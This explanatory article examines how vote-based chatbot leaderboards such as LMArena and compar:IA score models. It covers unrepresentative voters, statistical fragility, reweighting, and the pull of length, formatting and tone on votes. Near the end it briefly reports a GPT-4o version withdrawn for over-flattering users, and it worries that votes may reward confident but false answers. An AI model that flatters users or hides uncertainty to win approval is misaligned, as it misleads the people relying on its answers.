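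A small set of votes can produce large gaps between models by chance, so LMArena drew 20 random samples of general prompts and 20 of hard prompts, each with as many votes as the expert set. The top 30 models were on average 56 points apart on general prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. The wider gap on expert prompts is therefore probably not due to chance. LMArena attributes it to experts' higher standards, but demanding questions could have the same effect with ordinary voters, because weaker models make more obvious mistakes on them.

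The labelling model receives only the text of a prompt, with no information about who wrote it. Arena's descriptions of the category make this easy to miss. A help page from March 2026 describes the prompts as "created by expert contributors", and *Studying the Frontier* attributes them to expert users.

One of LMArena's own examples of an expert prompt asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed point theorem, a result in mathematics, and of how it helps to prove that games have equilibria. An economist could have written it to test the models' explanations, but it seems at least as likely to have come from a student who had just met the theorem. People often ask difficult questions because they don't know the answer. They know better than anyone what they want from an explanation, but they may not be able to tell whether they got it, and may have to choose between two explanations by how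 clear and confident each one sounds.

The same goes for the occupational rankings, which sort prompts by subject. A question about a scan counts as medicine whether it comes from a patient or a radiologist. On Showdown, most health questions came from people outside healthcare. If Arena is at all similar, its medical ranking mostly reflects which answers patients and other lay people like. That could be why GPT-4o did well in medicine despite being among the models that lost most on expert prompts, though the two rankings also differ in other ways.

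Even answers to practical questions can be hard to judge when people vote. In another of LMArena's examples, a prompt classed as hard but not expert, someone asks for advice about a stubborn kind of algae in their aquarium. They will know in a few weeks whether the advice worked, but they are asked to vote as soon as they have read it.

LMArena acknowledges that its labels are noisier than those of human experts would be. To support the labels, it compares the expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI test built from tasks and judgments supplied by professionals. Among the five models they share, both rank Claude Opus 4.1 first, Grok 4 fourth and GPT-4o last, but they reverse the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This close agreement suggests that votes on difficult prompts at least partly reflect quality. But the comparison covers only five models, and voters could rank a clearly weaker model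 last without being able to tell which of two good answers is correct.

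## How the votes of an unrepresentative crowd become one score

Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because they face different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its battles against old, weak models may be worse than one that wins half its battles against the newest ones. To allow for this, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers use the same formula to train reward models. On Arena it gives each AI model a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one model should beat the other:

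P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' Arena scores. The 400 comes from Elo, the chess rating system, which Arena also used at first. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, or a 91% chance, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, so Arena has to choose the overall level. It gave one model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114 and shifted all the others to match (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

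The score gaps between leading models look larger than the differences in how often they win. Claude Opus 4.5's 105-point lead over Grok 4.1 on expert prompts corresponds to winning about 65% of the battles between them. When about 60 points separated the first and thirtieth models in the overall ranking, the first would have beaten the thirtieth only about 59% of the time.

A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Chiang and colleagues gave less weight to votes on pairs of models that the site had drawn often, so that every pair would count equally. They then calculated an uncertainty interval around each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

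Arena calculates scores from votes without accounting for who cast them. It corrects for how often each pair of models appears, but not for how often each person or kind of person votes. It can also adjust for the length and formatting of answers (style control), but this doesn't change how much weight each voter has.

### One strength for everyone

The formula assumes that each model has a single strength, which is the same for every voter and every prompt. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing the odds across pairs of models. If A beats B with odds of three to two, and B beats C with odds of two to one, A should beat C with odds of three to one.

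*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it failed for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that had a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Two versions of the same model answer in mostly the same way, so voters compare them on the few things that differ, and the better one wins more consistently. Its log-odds of winning were about 1.37 times what the scores implied. This matters to a company deciding whether its new version is better than the old one, but correcting for it barely changed the order of the ranking.

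Differences between voters are harder to deal with. As *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out, fitting one Bradley-Terry model treats those differences as noise around a ranking that everyone shares. Suppose 60 of 100 people always prefer model A and the other 40 always prefer model B. The two models' scores come out the same as if each of the 100 people had picked A 60% of the time.

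*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, tastes are more mixed. Both populations produce the same results for every pair of models, and therefore the same ranking, with a first and f last. The top three include everyone's favourite in the mixed population, but in the divided one they are the three models that 40% of people like least.

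It is unclear how divided Arena's voters are. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and compared it with the overall ranking. For 66 of them, the correlation was below 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The paper concludes that many users have fundamentally different preferences. Some surely do, but a ranking based on one person's votes is very noisy, and many of these rankings could look random even if everyone had the same taste. Rankings computed from the same data with the older Elo method also diverged much less.

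### When the wrong model wins

Suppose 10,000 people each vote once between models A and B. Software developers choose A 60% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40%. Developers cast 80% of the votes but make up 20% of the target population, the people whose preferences the score should describe.

A's share of the votes: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

A's share in the target population: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

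Turning the formula around gives the gap in points for any share of wins, p:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

With 56% of the votes, A leads by about 42 points, but in the target population it would trail by about 42. The ranking puts the wrong model first and misstates the gap by 84 points, more than the roughly 60 that separated the top 30 models.

The published score would not reveal the mistake. With 10,000 votes, the 95% interval for A's lead would run from about 35 to 49 points. With a million votes, it would run from about 41 to 43. The interval reflects only chance variation in which votes came in from this crowd, so collecting more votes from the same crowd narrows it but leaves it centred on the wrong number.

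Arena already has enough votes that this kind of luck matters fairly little. Its text ranking in November 2026 averaged about 43,000 battles per model, enough for an interval of roughly 3 points either way.

The 60% and 40% are invented, and the real differences between groups may be smaller. If developers chose A 52% of the time and everyone else chose it 48% of the time, A would lead by 8 points when it should trail by 8. That error is much smaller, but it could still decide which model ranks first.

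### Why a huge sample can be worth 17 people

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out an exact formula for the error of a sample that isn't random. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018), the error is the product of three quantities:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer across the whole population, including everyone who stayed away. If people who prefer A are just as likely to vote as people who prefer B, ρ and the error are both zero.

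In the example, suppose that voters are 1% of the target population, which here means all users of AI. The middle term is then √(0.99/0.01), or 9.95. Since 44% of users prefer A, σ is √(0.44 × 0.56), or 0.496. The error is 12 percentage points, so ρ must be 0.0243:

0.0243 × 9.95 × 0.496 = 0.12

In this case, a correlation of only 0.0243 means that 4% of developers vote, compared with 0.25% of everyone else, so developers are 16 times as likely to take part.

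A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 12 percentage points when n is about 17. Arena's result would therefore be about as accurate as a poll of 17 randomly chosen users. This holds whether the 1% who vote are ten thousand people or ten million, as long as the mix of voters stays the same.

Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large pre-election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and supporting Donald Trump, meaning Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a misleading estimate.

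He could estimate the correlation because the election later revealed how people had voted. It can't be estimated from the sample alone, since everyone in the sample took part. Arena has no such later result, so someone would have to show the same pairs of answers to a random sample of the target population and compare their choices with the voters'.

The formula applies to averages and assumes that people answer sincerely. The figure of 17 applies only to this simple case, because a real Arena score combines results against many opponents. But collecting more votes from the same unrepresentative mix of people won't correct a real score either.

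### How few votes can change a rank

A ranking can also be fragile because the leading models are so close in score. Huang and colleagues looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change which model ranked first. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

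The two votes were unusual because GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues chose them because they had the most influence, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the top model. Their result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so it matters little which came first, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking was unreliable. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team in a basketball ranking.

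The winner on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of the 3,355 human judgments, or 2.74%, before a different model came first. They suggest that the experts and the better questions may explain this. But MT-bench compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the winner harder to change.

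Careless voting is a more realistic threat than the loss of two particular votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some votes in a set of about 55,000 from Arena with random ones. When they replaced 10%, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and a third model stayed in 21st place. When they replaced 1%, two of the three didn't move and the other fell by two places. All three ranked well below the top and together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so their scores rested on relatively few votes.

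No one knows how many of Arena's votes are careless. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found over 1,000 battles in the 2025 data in which the prompt was only a greeting. The answers were often nearly identical, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Some may have had a reason, such as a friendlier tone, but many probably chose carelessly. If careless votes are random, they mostly pull models' scores closer together, which makes the ranking less certain without favouring any particular company.

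A change in the prompts can do more lasting damage, especially when Arena has retired some of the models. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. The researchers ran 1,000 battles mostly on the first kind and then 1,000 mostly on the second, once with all four models throughout and once with D removed halfway.

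The two versions produced different rankings. When D was retired early, B's easy wins on the first task still counted, but B was never compared with D on the second task, where D would usually have won. B and C ranked higher than they did when all four stayed in, and A and D ranked lower.

Singh and colleagues chose the win rates in their example, and few real models are likely to go from winning 90% of the time to winning 20%. But the conditions they describe exist on Arena. They found that the site had largely stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models, and the mix of prompts has changed a great deal. The real votes are more reassuring. Chen and colleagues found steady win rates in 2024, which makes a wholesale reshuffling unlikely over those months.

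### Reweighting the voters

Pollsters often have too many answers from some groups and too few from others. A common remedy is post-stratification, which reweights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. In the worked example, developers cast 80% of the votes but make up 20% of the population, so each of their votes would count as a quarter of a vote and everyone else's would count as four. A's share would fall from 56% to 44%, the correct figure for the population.

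The correction increases the uncertainty from about 7 points either way to about 12, because the result now depends mostly on the 2,000 votes from people who aren't developers. It is still worthwhile because it removes an error of 84 points.

Arena can't currently reweight votes by whether the voter is a developer, because it doesn't know which voters are. The language of the prompt is one of the few clues about voters that it could use. Reweighting by language would reduce the influence of a surge of Russian speakers, for example, but it wouldn't distinguish the programmers among them from everyone else.

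Asking voters a few questions about themselves would help, though some would leave rather than answer. The Basque arena asked such questions and still attracted many voters, but it also offered prizes.

Even with good data on voters, post-stratification works only if the voters in each group are like the non-voters in that group. Suppose the non-developers who visit Arena are mostly technology enthusiasts and choose A 50% of the time, while non-developers in general still choose it 40% of the time. A would get 58% of the votes. Reweighting would lower that to 52%, leaving A about 14 rating points ahead when it should be 42 behind. Asking voters about their occupation wouldn't reveal the problem, but asking about their interest in technology might, provided someone also knew how common that interest is in the target population.

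That second kind of information is scarce too. A national census covers residents, and most surveys of AI users come from companies that study their own customers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by recruiting people from chosen demographic groups in the United States and Britain and adjusting the results to census data. It still uses demographic groups as a stand-in for preferences, though two women of the same age and education may want very different things from a chatbot. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes a similar approach for training data but describes such quotas as "imperfect proxies for values".

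### Separate rankings by prompt

Arena can publish separate rankings for coding, mathematics or creative writing without knowing anything about its voters. If developers prefer A only because they ask more coding questions, and A is better at coding, separate rankings solve the problem. A would lead in coding and B in everything else, and readers could use the ranking they needed.

Model rankings differ by subject. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes from 2025 into 53 categories and compared the ranking in each category with the overall ranking. The correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance and a few other categories, but 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for processing and analysing data. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall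 and first in mathematics.

Some of this variation is chance, because each of the 53 categories has only about 2,600 votes on average, spread over 53 models. Jung and colleagues adjusted for small samples, but a model's exact rank in a category still isn't very reliable. However, MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics, 138 wins and 30 losses, is too lopsided to be luck.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard takes the idea further. Haghtalab and colleagues describe it as producing a ranking for each prompt. It uses Arena's votes to predict which models would do best on that prompt, so someone asking for a note about a barking dog could see a different ranking from someone asking for a Python script.

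But a ranking for one kind of prompt still reflects the people who vote on that kind of prompt. If developers and teachers ask for the same note and prefer different versions, a separate ranking for such notes doesn't help the teachers, because developers still outnumber them. If topic explains only about half of the link between profession and preference, as the Showdown data suggest, separate rankings would leave the other half of the problem unsolved.

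### Rankings the reader can adjust

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets readers choose categories of prompts and set how much each counts. The ranking changes with these choices, and readers can open individual prompts to check whether a category contains what its name suggests. In one scenario, a team building a tutoring app for teenagers removes software development and advanced topics and gives extra weight to explanations suited to the audience.

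Jung and colleagues tried the tool in 45-minute interviews with ten people, all with experience developing or evaluating AI models. They conclude that it made the rankings more transparent and helped people judge models for their own purposes. The study was too small to show whether people end up choosing better models. It also didn't include anyone who only uses chatbots, and those users may not want to set weights for dozens of categories.

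The tool is most useful to someone who knows what they need. But it reweights only the prompts, so the votes still come from Arena's visitors. The tutoring team can see which answers to history questions won on Arena, but not which ones teenagers would have preferred or learned more from. The app's developer also sets the sliders, so the teenagers have no say in the weighting either.

Other researchers have tried to stop large minorities from being overlooked in a single ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule for the top of the list. In a top three, for example, no more than a third of users should prefer any one outside model to all three. In their divided population, 40% of people prefer f to a, b and c, so f would have to move up. They found that Arena's standard method can break this rule on data derived from real votes, and that their own method does much better.

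Their method needs several comparisons from each person, and the number grows with the length of the list. In Arena's early data the average voter cast only two or three votes, so Arena would have to ask each voter for many more. The method also represents only groups that vote in large enough numbers. A minority that makes up 40% of the public but 2% of voters would still be too small to be represented.

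In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a mix of models that does as well as possible for the group it serves worst. They divided Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. On the combined votes, a method without this protection produced a single winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages. Their method produced a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This approach is less sensitive to how many votes each language has, but someone still has to decide which groups to protect, and dividing the same votes by profession could give a different answer.

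### Whose preferences should count

Each of these corrections needs a target population, and statistics can't determine what it should be. In the worked example, the winner depends on which target is chosen. The table keeps the same preferences (60% of developers and 40% of everyone else prefer A) and adds two more possible targets, with invented figures for the share of developers in each.

| What counts | Developers' share | A's share of wins | A's lead in points |
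|---|---|---|---|
| Each vote on the platform | 80% | 56% | +42 |
| Each message sent to a chatbot | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Each person who uses a chatbot | 20% | 44% | −42 |
| Each member of the public | 5% | 41% | −63 |

The case for counting active users is that they have the most direct stake in the answers. They know what they were trying to do and have to live with the result. It would be odd to choose a coding assistant by asking people who don't code. People who have hardly used AI may also struggle to say what they want from it, and their views could change after a few weeks of use. Active users are also easier to identify, because chatbot companies have records of who uses their products, while no one has a list of everyone those products affect.

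Weighting a ranking by use gives the most influence to the people who use AI most, which may be fair, since they receive most of the answers. But who uses AI now depends partly on how well earlier models served them. If chatbots write poor Basque, fewer Basque speakers will use them in Basque, and a ranking weighted by current use will give developers little reason to improve the models' Basque. People who gave up on a chatbot because its answers didn't suit them aren't counted at all, though a developer could learn a lot from them.

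One reason to count everyone affected is that an answer can affect people who never see the prompt. The neighbour with the barking dog receives the note but has no vote on it. The person who asked for it might prefer the firm version with the paragraph on noise rules, while the neighbour would much rather get the three friendly sentences. Pupils whose teachers use AI to write lessons and job applicants whose letters an AI summarizes also have no vote on the answers that affect them.

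Who votes also matters for questions about politics and history, because an answer that takes sides will please some voters and annoy others. Jung and colleagues found 81 battles on disputed questions in which voters chose between an answer that took a position and one that set out several views. The answer that took a position won 54% of the time, too close to half to show a preference in so small a sample. They worry that models could gain by agreeing with whichever group votes most. The tastes of a chatbot's keenest users are a poor guide to how it should answer such questions if it talks to the whole public.

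On the other hand, the neighbour's interests may not call for a vote on the wording. The neighbour might vote for the AI to refuse to write the note at all, which would make the AI useless to the person with the complaint. A rule against threats and false legal claims would protect the neighbour and still let the other person complain. "Everyone affected" is also hard to define and could include almost anyone.

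How much each person's preferences should count probably depends on what the votes are for. Someone choosing a tool for their own work should care most about people who do similar work, and a ranking based on active users in that field will serve them well. When a developer uses the same votes to train a chatbot for everyone, people who didn't vote have a much stronger claim to be represented. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues specified a target for the models, with every pair counting equally, but none for the people, so in practice the target is whoever votes.

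## What kinds of answer win votes

A vote shows which answer someone preferred but not why. If the person with the noisy neighbour chooses the full page over the three friendly sentences, they may have wanted the paragraph on noise rules, liked the firmer tone, or thought a longer answer with headings looked more thorough. Researchers can't ask them, so they compare winning and losing answers across many thousands of battles and look for what the winners have in common.

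### Style control on Arena

In August 2024 people were asking why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The answer in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) was partly presentation. LMSYS introduced style control, which adds four differences between the two answers to the rating formula: their length and their numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. Fitted to Arena's votes, the formula became:

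log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, and the other terms compare A's answer with B's. LMSYS measures each difference in proportion to the total for both answers. For length, this is:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the formula gives 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 0.33, because the same 20-token gap is much larger relative to the length of the answers. LMSYS then rescales these differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers.

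Each coefficient is how much one such unit adds to the log-odds of winning. The coefficient for length is 0.249, so one unit multiplies the odds by e^0.249, or 1.28. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is a standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point lead in Arena score. The same increase in bold text would raise the win rate from 50% to only 50.5%.

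A computer can estimate strengths and coefficients together because each model writes the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others. If a model wins mostly when its answer is longer, the formula attributes much of its success to length and lowers its estimated strength.

With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. These models are now obsolete, but voters' taste in style may have changed less. LMArena estimated the style coefficients on votes up to July 2025 and found them fairly stable over time.

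The small coefficients for formatting are easy to misread because long answers tend to have more lists and headings, and the formula divides the credit between features that usually appear together. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. LMSYS also warned that length may be correlated with quality. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and can make it better.

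### Cheerful answers

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional tone. The team used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emoji.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of battles, and they beat negative ones in 65%. Arena suggests this is because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and dislike it when the chatbot holds back.

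These win rates don't account for which models wrote the cheerful answers or how long they were. In the full formula, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was practically zero. Tone still affected the models' ranking. When the team adjusted for style and tone together, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

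### Bold text and varied vocabulary on compar:IA

More recently, in *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes, excluding ties, from French-language conversations on compar:IA, the French government's platform. One of the three works at compar:IA. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so they measured only text the voter could have seen when voting.

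They first looked at formatting alone, then added length and several measures of language. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All figures adjust for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
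| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (may be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (may be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

An 11% rise in the odds takes an evenly matched model from 50% of votes to only 52.6%, and the 16.8% rise for vocabulary takes it to 53.9%. The last column covers the 127,092 battles for which every measurement was available. Its percentages aren't directly comparable with Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues measured the plain difference between two answers instead of the proportional difference.

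To measure vocabulary, the researchers took 50-token stretches of an answer, calculated the share of distinct words in each, and averaged the shares. A stretch with 40 different words out of 50 would score 0.8. The average hardly depends on the answer's length. Technical terms, as well as good writing, may raise the score, but the link with votes remained, at 13.3%, when they left out capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names.

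The 16.8% also depends somewhat on the other measures in the formula. A simpler measure of word variety across the whole answer, which falls automatically as the answer gets longer, has a large negative coefficient. The two measures overlap, so the direction of the vocabulary result is more reliable than the exact figure. Readability scores added little.

Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when voters had seen only one reply from each model, but by only 3.1% in longer conversations. The figure for vocabulary fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text helps people find the main points when they have little else to judge by, and matters less once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But voters choose whether to continue, so those who do may care less about formatting or have different kinds of questions.

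Extra length also had diminishing returns. Among shorter answers, an additional standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, but among longer answers it raised them by only 6.3%. The median answer was 691 tokens long.

The link with bold text was positive in all 14 subjects with enough data, from education (15.0%) to politics and government (63.7%), though the estimates for smaller subjects are uncertain. It was also positive for most kinds of task, but negative for translation (−11.8%). The negative result could be chance, but it is plausible because people who want a translation have little use for bold text that wasn't in the original.

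Adjusting for everything in the last column moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rose 43. Models can move just as far on compar:IA's public ranking, which adjusts for length and formatting by default but lets readers turn the adjustment off. On 27 July 2026, turning it off moved GPT-5.3 from 1st to 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 from 28th to 2nd.

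### Whether style is a merit

A ranking that puts GPT-5.3 first may look more plausible than one that puts it 47th because of what people already believe about the models. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore checked whether adjusted rankings agreed better with tests that don't use votes. The broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. Its correlation with the ranking fell from 0.717 before any adjustment to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language.

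The result was similar for six narrower tests. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. The index doesn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, so it can't show whether the largest moves were improvements. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that style control clearly changes what a ranking measures, but they have no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures capability better.

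Two explanations fit these results. Voters may be swayed by how an answer looks, in which case the adjustment removes a bias. Or better models may write more complete and better organized answers, in which case the adjustment removes some of the credit they deserve. A heading, for example, can help someone find the right step in a set of instructions. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and ordinary votes can't show how much each contributes.

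A platform could test the effect of formatting directly by showing some voters an answer with bold text and headings and others the same words without them. Any difference in votes would then come from the formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend such a test. The test would not show whether voters chose the formatted version because it was easier to use or because it looked more impressive, but asking them to find a fact in each version might help determine which.

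Until someone runs the experiment, they advise platforms to publish both rankings. This seems right, since someone who reads answers on a screen may want the ranking that rewards clear headings, while someone who pastes the text into an email may prefer the one that doesn't.

### Accuracy

In early 2024, Arena's founders compared voters with experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. The experts judged 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, without knowing which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with individual experts in 72% to 83% of battles. The experts agreed with each other in 90% of the battles against Llama and 79% of those against GPT-3.5. The founders attributed much of the gap between voters and experts to voters making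 mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than Llama that even careless judges would often have agreed on the winner. Voters preferred it in 81.2% of battles, and the first expert did in 89.4%. If each had picked it at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 75% of the time, slightly more than the actual 72.8%. For the other comparisons between voters and experts, the same calculation gives 67% to 73%, and actual agreement was 5 to 12 points higher. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties, but it suggests that agreement of 72% to 83% is weaker evidence of careful voting than it appears.

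It is even weaker evidence about voting now. Today's leading models are much closer to one another than GPT-4 Turbo was to Llama 2 13B, and their remaining errors are presumably harder to spot. A Berkeley student with a search engine might also struggle to judge some of the questions people now ask.

Researchers can test more directly whether judges miss errors by adding errors on purpose. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. These judges weren't Arena's volunteers, but a volunteer who glances at two answers is unlikely to be better at catching a wrong date than someone hired to compare them.

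In July 2026 Arena published a much larger study. It took a random sample of battles and had AI systems extract the factual claims that could be checked on the web. Other AI systems searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena checked over 2 million claims this way, about 1.3 million of them from some 130,000 ordinary text battles.

About 87% of the claims in the text battles were true. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. Among the fields Arena compared, claims about law and government were the least accurate, while claims about mathematics were largely accurate.

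Across models, accuracy and popularity were only weakly related. Most of the models that voters liked best lost ground as Arena gave accuracy more weight. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally gained or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's lost or held steady. Models from Meta and Baidu fell sharply. Arena notes that a long answer full of facts can seem comprehensive and win a vote while introducing errors. This is another reason to be cautious about treating length as a merit.

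Accuracy and popularity can be weakly related across models even if every voter cares about the truth. If most models make errors at similar rates, other qualities will decide which are popular. The comparison also relies on AI fact-checkers, which will sometimes be wrong. Still, few voters are likely to look up five claims in each of two answers, so votes probably don't track accuracy closely.

Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. In each sampled battle, the model with the higher average probability of truth wins on accuracy, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. By default, accuracy results have a weight of 25% and votes 75%. A model doesn't lose on accuracy for making no checkable claims, so one that refused every question would do well on that measure, but it would get too few votes to rank well overall. Readers have to select the combined ranking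 in the filters, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

Checking an answer's claims addresses the worry behind style control more directly. Arena sees nothing wrong with rewarding good style, but warns that style can hide errors. Checking the claims measures those errors without penalizing an accurate answer for having headings.

### Flattery and confidence

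There is less evidence on whether voters reward flattery or a confident tone. LMArena's example of a very positive answer opens by calling the user's question "very specific and delightful", so that category probably includes some flattery. But it also includes encouragement and ordinary enthusiasm, and it doesn't show whether the chatbot agreed with something false. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users too much, but that case involved more than Arena's votes.

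An answer's confidence is separate from its tone, since a cheerful answer can still express doubt. None of the features in the Arena and compar:IA analyses measures how certain an answer sounds. Testing whether voters prefer confidence would require pairs of answers that make the same claims, some of them false, with one answer stating them plainly and the other expressing appropriate doubts. If voters preferred the confident version even when the claims were false, developers who trained on their votes would be teaching models to omit appropriate doubts.

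### Rising standards and old votes

Developers and researchers keep votes for years, so it matters if people start to judge answers differently after those votes are cast. In 2023 and 2024, Arena's voters rejected both answers increasingly often, with the rate rising by 1.71 percentage points a month for models that had not changed. Their choices between the two answers changed less.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a model of a voter who has a minimum standard. If neither answer meets it, the voter chooses "both are bad". Otherwise the voter picks the better one. A higher standard turns some wins into "both are bad" votes without changing which answer the voter thinks is better.

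The votes fit this account fairly well. The share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, almost exactly as much as rejections rose, and ties hardly changed. Rejections rose in each of 14 pairs of models that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Over the part of 2024 in the data, rejections rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of wins changed by less than 2 points. That share had fallen during 2023, but the early figures come from few votes on a small set of models.

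Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. Rejections increased by 1.30 points a month even for easy English questions with a single reply. They increased by 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart. The quality of the models in a voter's previous battle didn't make the next verdict harsher, so voters weren't reacting to a strong model they had just seen. They seem to have got used to better AI gradually, though Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters demanded more or just noticed more mistakes.

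By August 2024, a typical model on Arena would have scored about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles that month, slightly more than the 19.4% at the start. Voters' standards had risen along with the quality of the models.

At least on the evidence from 2024, a stored vote for one answer over another is still a reasonable guide to which one people would prefer. A verdict that an answer was good enough needs to be stored with its date, because standards were lower in 2023 than they were later. If a developer pools such verdicts from several years to teach a model what is acceptable, the older ones may be the wrong target, depending on the purpose.

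Even a vote that picks a winner only compares two answers. People might now reject both notes from a 2023 battle, including the winner. A reward model trained on that battle learns that the winner was better than the loser, which may still be true, but it doesn't learn whether the winner was good.

Rising standards can also affect scores when a ranking counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues' own ratings do. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two-thirds of the votes that have a winner. If 64% of votes have a winner, it leads by about 75 points. If rising standards reduce that share to 50%, its lead shrinks to about 58 points, even though voters' preferences between the two models haven't changed.

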